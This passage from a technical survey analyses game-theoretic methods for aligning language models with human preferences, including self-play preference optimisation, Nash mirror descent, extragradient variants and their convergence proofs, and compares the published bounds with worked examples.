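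Their alternative is a game with k + 1 players. Each submits a policy and wins if the user strictly prefers its response to all k of the others. The game has an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same policy. Among k + 1 responses from that policy, the chance that a particular one is strictly the best is at most 1/(k + 1). No player can do better by switching, so no opponent can beat k samples from the equilibrium policy more often than that. The k samples therefore win at least k/(k + 1) of the time, which is 67% with two samples, 75% with three and 90% with nine. Cai and Zheng also show that no method can guarantee a higher rate for all populations.

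In the 51–49 example with k = 2, the new policy gives A about 50.5% of the time. An opponent that always gives B wins only if the user prefers B and both samples are A, which happens 12.5% of the time.

How useful this is depends on what produces the 51%. The argument so far assumes that each user has a fixed favourite. If every user is instead nearly indifferent and judges each copy afresh, with some noise, two copies of A beat one B about two thirds of the time, so repeating A is no longer a waste. Both populations produce the same pairwise percentages, so a preference model trained only on those percentages would be the same for both. To distinguish them, developers would need to know who made each choice.

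The two-player equilibrium is still optimal for a model that gives one answer, as Cai and Zheng accept. Their bound gives a policy designed for nine samples only a 10% guarantee if the user sees just one. They also assume that users, or software acting for them, can pick out the best response, and they report no experiments with language models.

### More opponents in training

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, use many players for a different purpose. They regard a single opponent as too narrow a test when annotators and criteria vary, so they train each policy against a population. All n players move at once, and player i maximises

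E[ P(y_i ≻ all the other responses) ] − β KL(π_i ‖ π_ref).

If the KL terms vanish, each player wins 1/n of the time at the equilibrium. The training rule, however, replaces this comparison of one against many with an average of pairwise win rates. To form its next policy, player i takes the geometric mean of the other players' probabilities for y and multiplies it by

exp( η × average over j of P(y ≻ π_j) ),

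where η is a step size, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If all the players hold the same policy π, the geometric mean is π and the average is P(y ≻ π). The rule is then ordinary self-play between two players.

Cai and Zheng point out that in a game where each player earns its average pairwise win rate, the equilibrium policy of the two-player game is also an equilibrium for n players, so the larger game offers no theoretical advantage. The larger game also has the same failure with repeated samples. Wu and colleagues use weighted combinations of earlier versions of the model as opponents. This may well make training steadier or improve benchmark results, but Cai and Zheng note that different opponents break the symmetry, so the procedure no longer solves the original game. The objective also contains only one preference function, so adding opponents does not add kinds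 of annotator.

### A leader and a follower

Pásztor and colleagues change the order of play. A leader with policy π gives a response y, and a follower with policy ω sees it before giving its own response y'. They solve

max_π min_ω E[ P(y ≻ y') + β_F KL(ω ‖ ω_ref) − β_L KL(π ‖ π_ref) ],

with y from π(·|x) and y' from ω(·|x, y). This is a Stackelberg game, the economists' name for a game in which one side commits first. The solution is unique if both penalty weights are positive and the leader's reference policy gives every response some probability. Without penalties there is always a solution that involves no chance, because the follower sees the leader's actual response and the leader gains nothing by randomising.

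In the A–B–C cycle, the follower answers A with C, C with B, and B with A. The leader chooses A, which wins 40% of the time against its strongest rival, compared with 30% for C and 10% for B. A's 40% is below the 50% that the equilibrium guarantees. Pásztor and colleagues count the leader's predictability as an advantage where applications need consistent answers. Shi and colleagues value the equilibrium's randomness because it preserves some of the diversity in people's preferences.

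The follower is perhaps the more useful half of the proposal. One language model can play both parts if a second turn of the conversation asks it to improve its previous answer, so a user who dislikes the first response can ask for another. In the example with three equal groups, a user who wants y₁ finds it within two samples from the equilibrium policy 56% of the time and within three samples 70% of the time. A leader and follower raise these figures to 67% and 100%, because the follower moves around the cycle. But sampling from the equilibrium policy without repeats also gives 67% and 100%, so the gain comes from avoiding repeats and does not require a follower.

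The refinement also needs a cycle in the preferences to have any effect. In the 51–49 example, the leader gives A and the follower's best reply is to repeat A, which ties, while B would win only 49% of the time, so the minority is no better off. Like the ordinary preference game, the method depends on an accurate preference function for the whole population, and the follower's training doesn't include feedback from the individual user it is meant to serve.

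### Several criteria at once

A response can be accurate but rude. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, give each criterion k its own preference function P^k and look for a policy that does well on all of them. Their starting target is the Blackwell winner, a policy meant to do well against an opponent who chooses both the rival policy and the criterion for the comparison.

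The 50% guarantee no longer holds after this change. Suppose A always beats B on one criterion and B always beats A on the other. If the trained policy moves first, its best choice is to give each response half the time. The opponent then gives A and picks the first criterion, and the policy gets only 25% because half its responses are A and tie, while the rest lose. If the opponent's policy had to move first, the trained policy could copy it and get 50% on both criteria. The order of play therefore matters, so the minimax theorem doesn't hold here, and proofs about self-play that rely on it fail too.

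Zhang and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the opponent near the reference policy. For one prompt, their maximum-entropy Blackwell winner solves

max_π min_k min_π' P^k(π ≻ π') + β KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

The penalty limits how extreme the opponent can be and removes the need to train it. For a fixed criterion the best opponent has an exact formula, proportional to π_ref(y') exp(−P^k(π ≻ y')/β). Substituting it leaves

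−β log E[ exp( −P^k(π ≻ y')/β ) ], with y' from π_ref,

which is the policy's score on criterion k. PROSPER, their algorithm, draws responses from both the current policy and the reference policy, asks a judge to compare them on every criterion, and estimates these scores. For each prompt it picks the criterion with the lowest score. It then gives more weight to the reference responses that do best against the current policy, and measures how often a candidate response beats this weighted set. A squared-loss regression raises the probability of candidates that do so more often than others. Only one policy needs training.

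One could keep the two-player game by combining the criteria into one preference with fixed weights. The equilibrium would then win at least half the time on the weighted average. In the example above, equal weights make A and B tie, so always giving A is an equilibrium, even though A loses every comparison with B on the second criterion. Using the Blackwell winner instead exposes such failures, but the criterion with the lowest score on a prompt then controls the update for that prompt, even if it is trivial or badly judged.

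### A Markov chain in place of an opponent

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object to the worst-case opponent itself. A policy that prepares for the strongest possible rival is pessimistic, they argue, and it isn't clear that fine-tuning should be. They describe improvement as a sequence of replacements instead. Start with a response y and replace it with y' with probability

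M(y → y') = π_ref(y') exp(U(y, y')) / Z(y),

where U(y, y') is larger the more people prefer y' to y, and Z(y) makes the probabilities sum to one. Repeating the step produces a Markov chain, a random process in which each state depends only on the one before. The target is its stationary distribution, the mixture that another step leaves unchanged.

For the A–B–C cycle, if U is the log-odds that y' beats y and the reference is uniform, the stationary distribution gives A, B and C about 42%, 24% and 34% of the time. A game with the same log-odds as its payoff and a KL weight of 1 gives 45%, 18% and 37%. The chain runs without an opponent, and Koriyama and Liang prove that it approaches its target at a geometric rate, meaning the remaining distance shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step. But its target lacks the protection that motivated the game, because always giving A beats the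 stationary mixture 56% of the time. The log-odds game doesn't have the 50% guarantee either, even without a KL penalty, but the game with plain win probabilities approaches that guarantee as β falls.

The chain and the game also give similar results for some preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds are r(y') − r(y). The term r(y) cancels when the probabilities are normalised, so the next response does not depend on the current one, and a single step of the chain reaches the standard RLHF solution with β = 1. The regularised game with this payoff has the same solution. Koriyama and Liang prove that when U is close to a sum of one function of y and one of y', the chain and the game make the same first-order correction to the RLHF solution, and both make it within two steps. For such preferences, the choice between them matters much less than in a strong cycle such as A–B–C.

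## Proofs about the average of all training checkpoints

Self-play produces a sequence of policies, and developers save some or all of them as checkpoints. A convergence proof can apply to the last policy (last-iterate convergence) or to the mixture of all of them (average-iterate convergence). Last-iterate convergence implies average-iterate convergence, but the average can also converge to the solution while the policies circle it without getting closer.

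### Why simple updates circle the solution

The standard example is the game f(u, v) = uv, where u and v can be any numbers. Its saddle point is u = v = 0, because the payoff stays 0 if only one player changes their number. The game is bilinear, meaning that the payoff is linear in each player's choice. The preference game without KL penalties is also bilinear, with the players' probabilities in place of u and v.

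Suppose both players take a gradient step of size α at the same time, each in the direction that improves its own payoff:

u_new = u + αv, v_new = v − αu.

When we square both and add them, the cross terms cancel:

u_new² + v_new² = (1 + α²)(u² + v²).

Every step therefore multiplies the distance from the saddle point by √(1 + α²). With α = 0.1, the distance grows by only about 0.5% per step, but by about 145-fold over 1,000 steps. The path spirals outward, completing a turn about every 63 steps. Smaller steps slow this drift but don't reverse it.

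With α = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, the final point is 1.65 times as far from the saddle point as the starting point, but the average of the 10,000 points is less than 1% as far. The points spiral around the saddle point, so their deviations from it largely cancel in the average.

### The mirror-descent update

Plain gradient steps suit numbers better than probabilities, which must stay positive and add up to one. Mirror descent is a gradient method that can measure the size of a step by KL divergence instead of straight-line distance. In round t of self-play it chooses the policy π that maximises

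P(π ≻ π_t) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_t),

where η is the step size. This is the standard RLHF objective with the win rate against π_t as the reward, π_t as the reference policy and β = 1/η, so the solution has the same form:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp( η P(y ≻ π_t) ) / Z_t.

In the shorter notation, the update is π_{t+1} ∝ π_t exp(ηPπ_t), also called multiplicative weights or Hedge. In the A–B–C cycle, one update from a uniform policy with η = 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.367, 0.311 and 0.322.

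Multiplying out the first t updates gives

π_{t+1} ∝ π_1 exp( ηt Pπ̄_t ),

where π̄_t is the equal mixture of the first t policies. Each new policy is thus a softened best reply to the average of its predecessors. The weight of the KL penalty that holds it near π_1 is 1/(ηt), which fades as training goes on.

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, point out that every exact update beats the policy it replaces. Keeping π_t would score 1/2 on the objective, so the maximiser scores at least as much, and

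P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ 1/2 + KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t)/η.

They describe this as monotonic improvement. However, when preferences form a cycle, a policy can keep beating its predecessor and still end up where it started. If C beats A, B beats C and A beats B, for example, the policy can move from A to C to B and back to A.

In the A–B–C game the exact updates even lead away from the equilibrium policy π*. Taking logarithms of the update and averaging over responses from π* gives

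KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π* ‖ π_t) = log Z_t − η P(π* ≻ π_t).

All three responses tie with π*, so P(π* ≻ π_t) is 1/2 for every π_t. Z_t is the average of exp(ηP(y ≻ π_t)) over responses y drawn from π_t, and the average win rate of these responses against π_t is also 1/2. The average of an exponential exceeds the exponential of the average unless all the values are equal, so log Z_t is greater than η/2. The divergence from the equilibrium therefore grows in every round, for any step size, unless training starts at the equilibrium.

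### From regret to exploitability

Regret is the amount by which the best fixed policy, chosen with hindsight, would have outscored the policies that the learner actually used. In self-play the opponent in round t is π_t itself, so the learner wins half the time in each round and its total over T rounds is T/2. Hence

Regret(T) = max_π Σ_t P(π ≻ π_t) − T/2.

A no-regret method is one that guarantees that Regret(T)/T tends to zero. The payoff is linear in the opponent's probabilities, so the sum of win rates against T policies equals T times the win rate against their mixture π̄_T. Dividing by T gives

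Regret(T)/T = max_π P(π ≻ π̄_T) − 1/2 = exploitability(π̄_T).

The mixture's exploitability equals the average regret, so any method whose regret grows as √T produces a mixture with exploitability of order 1/√T.

Mirror descent is such a method. Repeating the earlier calculation with an arbitrary policy π in place of π* gives

η P(π ≻ π_t) = KL(π ‖ π_t) − KL(π ‖ π_{t+1}) + log Z_t.

Because win rates lie between 0 and 1 and average 1/2 here, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) bounds log Z_t by η/2 + η²/8. When we add up all the rounds, each divergence cancels with its neighbour except the first and the last, and dropping the last can only loosen the bound:

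Σ_t [ P(π ≻ π_t) − 1/2 ] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_1)/η + ηT/8.

Let D be the largest divergence of any policy from π_1. Setting η = √(8D/T) makes the two terms equal, and the exploitability of the mixture is then at most √(D/(2T)). Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds.

### SPO, SPPO and theoretical DNO

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) give the most general form of this argument in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Earlier work had shown that if two players each run a no-regret method, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. They observe that in a preference game, two copies that start from the same policy receive the same feedback and make the same changes, so one copy playing against itself is enough. Their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), works with any no-regret algorithm. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the mixture of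 checkpoints after T rounds is within 2 Regret(T)/T of the equilibrium. When one option beats all others by a clear margin, they prove a faster rate of order 1/T, up to logarithmic factors.

For language-model prompts, SPO reduces to the mirror-descent update above, but Swamy and colleagues tested it only on control tasks. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot moves about a plane, and each final position loses to any position in the 45-degree slice ahead of it. By symmetry, the equilibrium should spread the final positions evenly around the centre. But during training the robot swept round in full circles, so its positions matched the expected equilibrium only on average. A policy saved at any point in training would lose to one that stopped slightly further around the circle.

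Applying the exact update to a language model would require the win rate of every possible response, so practical methods train the network to approximate it from samples. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, independently gave their method the same name as SPO and abbreviate it SPPO. They take the logarithm of the update,

log( π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y) ) = η P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t,

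and fit it by least squares on responses sampled from π_t. In the version they use for training, the loss is

L_SPPO(π) = E[ ( log( π(y)/π_t(y) ) − η( P̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2 ) )² ].

The loss uses P̂, an estimate of the win rate from a few sampled opponents (five in the main experiments), and approximates log Z_t by the constant η/2. The paper's theorem gives a duality gap of order 1/√T for the policy mixture, but it applies to the loss with the exact log Z_t. It also assumes that the network can represent each updated policy exactly and that training finds it.

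The inequalities above place log Z_t between η/2 and η/2 + η²/8, so replacing it with η/2 is accurate for the small step sizes in the theorem, which are of order 1/√T. The constant matters more in the experiments, which used η of about 1,000. Wu and colleagues show that η/2 is right if the outcome of each comparison is like a coin toss, whereas a strict ranking of many responses gives log((e^η − 1)/η). At η = 1,000 the two values are 500 and 993.

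With so large a step, the loss also has targets that no policy can reach. A response that wins 60% of the time would have to become e^100 times as probable, which is impossible if its probability already exceeds e^−100. An error of 0.1 in the estimated win rate changes the exponent in that factor by 100. SPPO's practical results come from a step size far from the one in its proof.

The theoretical form of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) avoids log Z_t by comparing two responses. Let

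Δ = P(y₁ ≻ π_t) − P(y₂ ≻ π_t),

h_t(π) = log( π(y₁)/π_t(y₁) ) − log( π(y₂)/π_t(y₂) ).

The exact update satisfies h_t = ηΔ, because the normaliser is the same for both responses and cancels. Rosset and colleagues turn this into a classification problem with the cross-entropy loss

L_DNO(π) = −E[ σ(Δ) log σ(h_t(π)/η) + σ(−Δ) log σ(−h_t(π)/η) ].

(Their step size η is 1/η in the notation used here.) The loss is smallest when the prediction σ(h_t/η) equals the target σ(Δ), which again gives h_t = ηΔ. Since Δ lies between −1 and 1, the target lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The DPO loss instead has a target of 1 for every winner, however narrow the win.

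Given the win rates, DNO approximates the whole update by regression on a finite sample. Rosset and colleagues prove that, with N pairs, the squared total variation distance between the learned policy and the exact update is at most of order 1/N. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of responses. The bound's constant depends on the number of candidate policies and on how well the sampled pairs cover the responses of the learned and exact policies. The proof assumes that the exact update is among the candidates and that the log-ratios are bounded.

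Direct Nash Optimization cites the SPO theorem for convergence to the equilibrium. That theorem covers exact updates, and the paper says the errors from each round should add to its guarantee. The regret argument does not directly prove this, because it tracks KL divergences, which can change a lot when the total variation barely changes. Halving the probability of a response that the policy gives once in a thousand times changes the total variation by only 0.0005, but it adds 0.69 to the KL divergence of an opponent that always gives this response. The loss also requires exact win rates, which annotators cannot supply. The practical variant, DNO-Prct, replaces this loss with a DPO-style loss on selected pairs.

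### Predicting the next opponent

Ordinary mirror descent reacts to the opponent it has just met. In self-play the next opponent is the learner's own next policy, which a small step leaves close to the current one, so the learner can predict it fairly well. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, use this in Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO). The method keeps an auxiliary policy ρ_t alongside the playing policy π_t and makes two updates per round:

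π_t ∝ ρ_t exp(ηPπ_{t−1}), then ρ_{t+1} ∝ ρ_t exp(ηPπ_t).

The first update uses the last opponent as a guess for the next one. The second starts from ρ_t again and uses the opponent that actually appeared, so errors in the guess do not accumulate. Together, the two updates make π_{t+1} depend on the sum of all win rates since the start of training, with the latest opponent counted twice.

The proof rests on a bound for optimistic methods that researchers in game theory had established a decade earlier:

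Regret(T) ≤ D/η + η Σ_t (prediction error)² − (1/(4η)) Σ_t (policy change)².

The prediction error is the largest difference between any response's win rates against π_t and against π_{t−1}. The policy change is the sum of the absolute changes in probability between those two policies. A win rate is an average over the opponent's responses, so the prediction error is never larger than the policy change. If η is at most 1/2, the negative sum cancels the positive one in every round except the first, which has no earlier policy to predict from. The regret is then at most D/η + η however long training lasts, and the exploitability of the mixture is of order 1/T.

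Zhang and colleagues state a duality gap of at most 4√D/T, but their proof gives this bound only when D is at most 1/4. For larger D, with η = 1/2, the proof gives a duality gap of at most (4D + 1)/T, which is an exploitability of at most (2D + 1/2)/T. Both bounds on the duality gap shrink as 1/T, but the second is much larger for a language model, where D is large.

The table compares this bound with √(D/(2T)) for the ordinary update. D = 1.10 corresponds to a uniform start over three responses. D = 139 comes from the earlier example of a policy that always gives the same 200-token response, and D would be larger for a rarer response. A dash marks a bound above 0.5, which is uninformative because exploitability never exceeds 0.5.

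| Rounds | Ordinary, D = 1.10 | Optimistic, D = 1.10 | Ordinary, D = 139 | Optimistic, D = 139 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.428 | – | – | – |
| 100 | 0.074 | 0.027 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.263 | 0.278 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.0003 | 0.083 | 0.028 |

With D = 139, the optimistic bound becomes the better of the two only after about 1,100 rounds. Zhang and colleagues attribute ONPO's benchmark results to the improved bound on the duality gap, but they trained their models for only three or five rounds, so the bound cannot explain the results.

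In practice, ONPO samples pairs from the current policy, uses a preference model to pick the winner of each, and minimises the squared difference between the log-ratio gap and η/2. This is the IPO loss with β = 1/η and ρ_t as the reference policy. Individual labels are noisy, but with unlimited data the minimiser is the exact update. ONPO therefore does not need win rates, whereas Zhang and colleagues calculate that SPPO would need more than a hundred comparisons to estimate one response's win rate to within 0.1.

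ONPO also leaves the KL penalties out of the game. With penalties, the prediction error would include changes in log-probabilities, which the negative sum cannot cancel. Zhang and colleagues argue that the penalties are unnecessary because each update stays close to the previous policy. But many small updates can add up to a large change, and the pull towards the starting policy weakens as 1/(ηt), as in ordinary mirror descent.

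### One model to deploy

All these theorems apply to the mixture of policies from every round. A developer could deploy the mixture exactly by keeping all the checkpoints and choosing one at random for each prompt. This is easy with three checkpoints, but after three rounds the bounds are too loose to guarantee almost anything. Storing 10,000 checkpoints of an eight-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would take 160 terabytes. Rosset and colleagues call deploying the mixture unrealistic. Averaging the checkpoints' weights takes little compute but would not produce the mixture. Training a new model to imitate samples from all the checkpoints would target the right mixture, but would add another training stage with its own errors.

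In practice, developers pick one checkpoint. The practical versions of SPO and DNO return the policy that does best on validation data, and ONPO returns the last one. A guarantee for the final policy requires either further conditions, such as KL penalties in the game, or a different update.

Choosing the best checkpoint does not recover the guarantee either. Suppose training on the A–B–C game produced seven checkpoints: two that always answer A, one that always answers B and four that always answer C. Their mixture is exactly the equilibrium. Individually, the A checkpoints have an exploitability of 0.10, the B checkpoint 0.40 and the C checkpoints 0.20, so even a perfect validation test could only select a checkpoint with an exploitability of 0.10.

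## Proofs about the final checkpoint

In the A–B–C game, every exact step of ordinary mirror descent moves the policy further from the equilibrium, so the last policy does not converge to it. A guarantee for the last policy therefore needs a different game or a different update. Most known proofs add the KL penalties and show that the final policy approaches the regularised equilibrium. The regularised equilibrium can still lose to some opponents more than half the time, so proving convergence to the original game's equilibrium requires a further argument.

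### How a penalty stops the circling

In the game f(u, v) = uv, simultaneous gradient steps spiral away from the saddle point at zero. Suppose each player also pays a small cost for being far from zero, so that the payoff becomes uv − (β/2)u² + (β/2)v². The saddle point stays where it was, and the steps become

u_new = (1 − αβ)u + αv, v_new = (1 − αβ)v − αu.

Squaring and adding gives

u_new² + v_new² = [ (1 − αβ)² + α² ] (u² + v²).

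The distance shrinks only if the pull towards zero outweighs the outward drift α², which requires α < 2β/(1 + β²). With α = 0.1, the distance falls by about 0.5% per step when β = 0.1 but grows by 0.4% per step when β = 0.01. A weaker penalty reduces the pull and also requires smaller steps, so the number of steps needed grows as 1/β².

The preference game behaves in much the same way. Write θ(y) for log π(y), ignoring any constant added to all responses, since normalising removes it. The fixed-point equation for the regularised equilibrium π_β is then

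θ = θ_ref + Pπ_θ/β.

Repeatedly substituting the latest policy into the right-hand side can cycle forever, so regularised mirror descent moves only a fraction ηβ of the way:

θ_{t+1} = (1 − ηβ)θ_t + ηβ(θ_ref + Pπ_t/β).

In terms of probabilities, this is π_{t+1} ∝ π_t^(1−ηβ) π_ref^(ηβ) exp(ηPπ_t). Setting β = 0 gives ordinary mirror descent, and setting ηβ = 1 gives repeated substitution. Subtracting the fixed-point equation shows what happens to the error:

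θ_{t+1} − θ_β = (1 − ηβ)(θ_t − θ_β) + ηP(π_t − π_β).

The factor 1 − ηβ shrinks the error. The win-rate term pushes the policy sideways, because multiplying P(π_t − π_β) by π_t − π_β and summing over responses gives zero, by the same cancellation that makes the regularised equilibrium unique. A sideways step of finite length still ends slightly further from the equilibrium, and the penalty has to offset that increase. Close to the regularised equilibrium of the A–B–C game with β = 0.01, the update converges if η is below about 1.76 and spirals outward if η is larger.

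### Nash-MD: a mixture as the opponent

The algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, Nash-MD, changes the opponent. Each update first forms a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies,

π̃_t ∝ π_t^(1−ηβ) π_ref^(ηβ),

and then takes a mirror-descent step that starts from this mixture and also plays against it:

π_{t+1} ∝ π̃_t exp(ηPπ̃_t).

The choice of opponent makes the convergence proof short. Let K_t be KL(π_β ‖ π_t), the divergence between the regularised equilibrium and the current policy. Forming the mixture gives

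KL(π_β ‖ π̃_t) ≤ (1 − ηβ)K_t + ηβ[ KL(π_β ‖ π_ref) − KL(π̃_t ‖ π_ref) ],

and the mirror-descent step gives

K_{t+1} ≤ KL(π_β ‖ π̃_t) + η[ 1/2 − P(π_β ≻ π̃_t) ] + 2η².

When we add the two inequalities, the bracketed terms combine into η[1/2 − V_β(π_β, π̃_t)]. This is never positive, because the equilibrium earns at least 1/2 in the regularised game against any opponent. What remains is

K_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ηβ)K_t + 2η².

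The terms combine neatly because the penalty and the win rate both refer to π̃_t. If the opponent were π_t, they would refer to different policies.

With a constant step size, the bound on the divergence levels off at 2η/β. A smaller η lowers this floor but slows the approach to it. Munos and colleagues therefore let the step size fall as η_t = 2/(β(t + 2)), which gives

K_T ≤ 8/(β²(T + 1)).

This bound falls below 0.01 after 80,000 updates for β = 0.1 and after 8 million for β = 0.01. The constants are loose. Using Hoeffding's lemma would replace 2η² with η²/8 and make the final bound 16 times smaller, but the bound would still decrease as 1/T.

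The result concerns KL divergence, but it also limits how much win rates can differ. If KL(π_β ‖ π) is K, no opponent's win rate against π differs from its win rate against π_β by more than √(K/2). With a divergence of 0.01, the two win rates therefore differ by at most about seven percentage points.

### INPO: regularised mirror descent from labelled pairs

Normalising the geometric mixture exactly would require summing over every possible response, so Munos and colleagues sample from an approximation. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) avoids the mixture by keeping the current policy as the opponent. Its method, INPO, uses the regularised mirror-descent update above and finds the new policy by minimising a squared loss on labelled pairs.

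For two responses y and y', let

h_t(π; y, y') = log( π(y)/π(y') ) − (1 − ηβ) log( π_t(y)/π_t(y') ) − ηβ log( π_ref(y)/π_ref(y') ).

(Zhang and colleagues write τ for β and η for what is 1/η here.) The normaliser cancels, and the exact update satisfies

h_t(π_{t+1}; y, y') = η[ P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t) ].

Nobody knows these win rates exactly. INPO samples both responses from π_t, asks an annotator which is better, and minimises

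L_INPO(π) = E[ ( h_t(π; y_w, y_l) − η/2 )² ].

Zhang and colleagues prove that this loss differs from the squared error against the true win rates only by a constant, so with unlimited data both have the same minimiser. ONPO, a later method from some of the same researchers, uses a similar loss without the penalty term.

Single comparisons can stand in for win rates when both responses are sampled from π_t. Averaged over many labels, the target for a pair is η(P(y ≻ y') − 1/2), which depends only on that pair. But h_t is always a difference between one number for y and one for y', so no policy can match every pair's target when preferences form a cycle. Under this sampling, the least-squares fit is η times the difference between the two responses' win rates against π_t. In the A–B–C game with a uniform π_t, C beats A directly, and the target for A against C is −0.1η. However, A wins 60% of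 the time against π_t and C only 47%, so the fitted gap is +0.13η, as the exact update requires.

Two theorems cover the exact updates. One bounds the mixture of all policies, whose duality gap in the regularised game is of order C√(D/T), where D is the largest divergence from the starting policy. The other bounds the KL divergence of the last policy:

K_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ηβ)K_t + 8C²η²,

and, with the same decreasing steps as Nash-MD,

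K_T ≤ 32C²/(β²(T + 1)).

Here C is the larger of 1 and Bβ, where B is an assumed limit on the size of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for every response and every policy that training produces.

These bounds explain little about the language models that Zhang and colleagues trained. Training ran for three iterations with a constant step size of 200 and β of about 0.0017. For that β, even the decreasing-step bound is above two million after three iterations.

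### Does INPO's policy stay close to the reference?

Zhou and colleagues object that Zhang and colleagues assume the limit B without verifying it, and add that it is not straightforward to verify or enforce. The 2024 paper on INPO predates this criticism, so it contains no reply. Zhang and colleagues do note in it that earlier analyses of RLHF make the same assumption, but common use doesn't show that the assumption is true.

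For exact updates, however, a short argument settles the matter. Let w_t be the difference θ_t − θ_ref before normalising. The update gives

w_{t+1} = (1 − ηβ)w_t + ηβ(Pπ_t/β).

Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, the entries of Pπ_t/β lie between 0 and 1/β. Training starts at the reference policy, where w is zero. If ηβ is at most 1, each update averages numbers between 0 and 1/β, so w stays in this range. Normalising subtracts another number in the same range, so the log-ratio is at most 1/β in absolute value. Hence B = 1/β and C = 1. The argument also covers the theorem's decreasing steps, because ηβ = 2/(t + 2) is never more than 1.

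Zhou and colleagues mention the same limit, 1/β, in an appendix, but they assume that the ratio is largest at the equilibrium, which the argument above doesn't need to assume. Their criticism of the INPO paper is fair, but it doesn't weaken the paper's theorem about exact updates. It matters more for a neural network, which fits each update only approximately from samples. An unsampled response can drift well outside the range, and nothing in the loss corrects it.

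### A faster rate for the same update

Two other methods rely on regularised mirror descent with a constant step size, and their proofs give a much better rate. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *COMAL*, show that if η is at most β/(β² + 0.5), then after T updates

KL(π_β ‖ π) ≤ (1 − ηβ/2)^T KL(π_β ‖ π_ref).

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, start from an existing algorithm called magnetic mirror descent. Each update maximises

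P(π ≻ π_t) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_t).

Each update pulls the new policy towards the reference policy, which is called the "magnet". If η is at most β/L², where L measures how sharply win rates respond to changes in the policies, each update divides the bound on the KL divergence by 1 + ηβ. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier result that this update is equivalent to regularised mirror descent with a step size of η/(1 + ηβ).

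INPO, the inner loop of COMAL and the inner loop of MPO (Magnetic Preference Optimization) thus use the same update with different step sizes. INPO's slower 1/T rate comes from its proof and its decreasing step sizes. Munos and colleagues mention that MTPO, an algorithm for multi-turn conversations, also has this update, and that its last policy converges at a speed that depends on the smallest positive probability in the reference policy.

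Convergence is called linear when the error shrinks by a constant factor with each update, because the error then falls along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If each update multiplies the error by 1 − ηβ, with ηβ = 0.01, a hundredfold reduction takes about 460 updates (0.99^460 ≈ 0.01), and another hundredfold reduction takes 460 more. Under a 1/T bound, each hundredfold reduction multiplies the total number of updates by 100.

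The step-size limit still means that training with a weak penalty takes many updates. Under Liu and colleagues' theorem, the largest permitted step is about 2β for small β, so each update reduces the divergence by a fraction of about β². A hundredfold reduction takes about 470 updates for β = 0.1 and 46,000 for β = 0.01.

### EGPO: a trial step first

Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO), from Zhou and colleagues, makes larger steps safe by finding out where the opponent is heading. It simplifies a method that Shicong Cen and colleagues proposed in 2021 for general zero-sum games. Each update has two parts:

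θ_{t+1/2} = (1 − ηβ)θ_t + ηβ(θ_ref + Pπ_t/β),

θ_{t+1} = (1 − ηβ)θ_t + ηβ(θ_ref + Pπ_{t+1/2}/β).

The first line is a trial step of regularised mirror descent. The second line returns to θ_t and repeats the step with the trial policy as the opponent. EGPO computes a new estimate of the opponent, which requires a second evaluation, whereas ONPO reuses the previous opponent.

In the penalised game uv − (β/2)u² + (β/2)v² with β = 0.01 and α = 0.1, each plain gradient step increases the distance from the saddle point by 0.4%. With a trial step added, each update instead decreases the distance by 0.6%.

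For exact updates, Zhou and colleagues prove that

K_T ≤ (1 − ηβ)^T K_0.

They also bound the duality gap of the last policy in the regularised game:

gap_β(π_T) ≤ ( 2|Y|²/β + 4/η )(1 − ηβ)^T K_0,

where |Y| is the number of possible responses. A bound on this gap requires control of KL(π_T ‖ π_β) as well as KL(π_β ‖ π_T), and they prove both. Munos and colleagues bound only KL(π_β ‖ π_T), which is why Zhou and colleagues make no claim about the regularised duality gap of Nash-MD.

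The theorem requires η ≤ 1/(β + 2|Y| + 1). The largest permitted step size no longer shrinks as β decreases, but it does shrink as the number of responses, |Y|, grows. Even for responses of two tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, η would have to be less than one thirty-billionth. The rate (1 − ηβ)^T therefore depends on |Y| through η, even though |Y| does not appear in the expression.

This dependence is avoidable. It arises because the proof bounds (p − q)ᵀP(p' − q'), where p, q, p' and q' are policies, by |Y| ‖p − q‖₁ ‖p' − q'‖₁. In fact, ½ ‖p − q‖₁ ‖p' − q'‖₁ is already an upper bound, because every win probability is within 1/2 of 1/2 and the entries of p − q and of p' − q' sum to zero. With this tighter bound, the proof of the KL bound for exact updates works whenever η ≤ 1/(β + 1/2), and the factor |Y|² disappears from the bound on the duality gap.

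The table gives the approximate number of updates needed to shrink the bound on the KL divergence by a factor of 100 at the largest permitted step size. Each EGPO update counts as one, although it evaluates two opponents.

| β | Regularised mirror descent | EGPO as stated, 3 responses | EGPO as stated, 100 responses | EGPO with η = 1/(β + 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 470 | 320 | 9,300 | 25 |
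| 0.01 | 46,000 | 3,200 | 93,000 | 230 |

EGPO's published constants give it the better guarantee only when there are few responses or β is very small. If the sharper inequality is used instead, EGPO has the better guarantee at both values of β for any number of responses.

### Back to the original game with a small penalty

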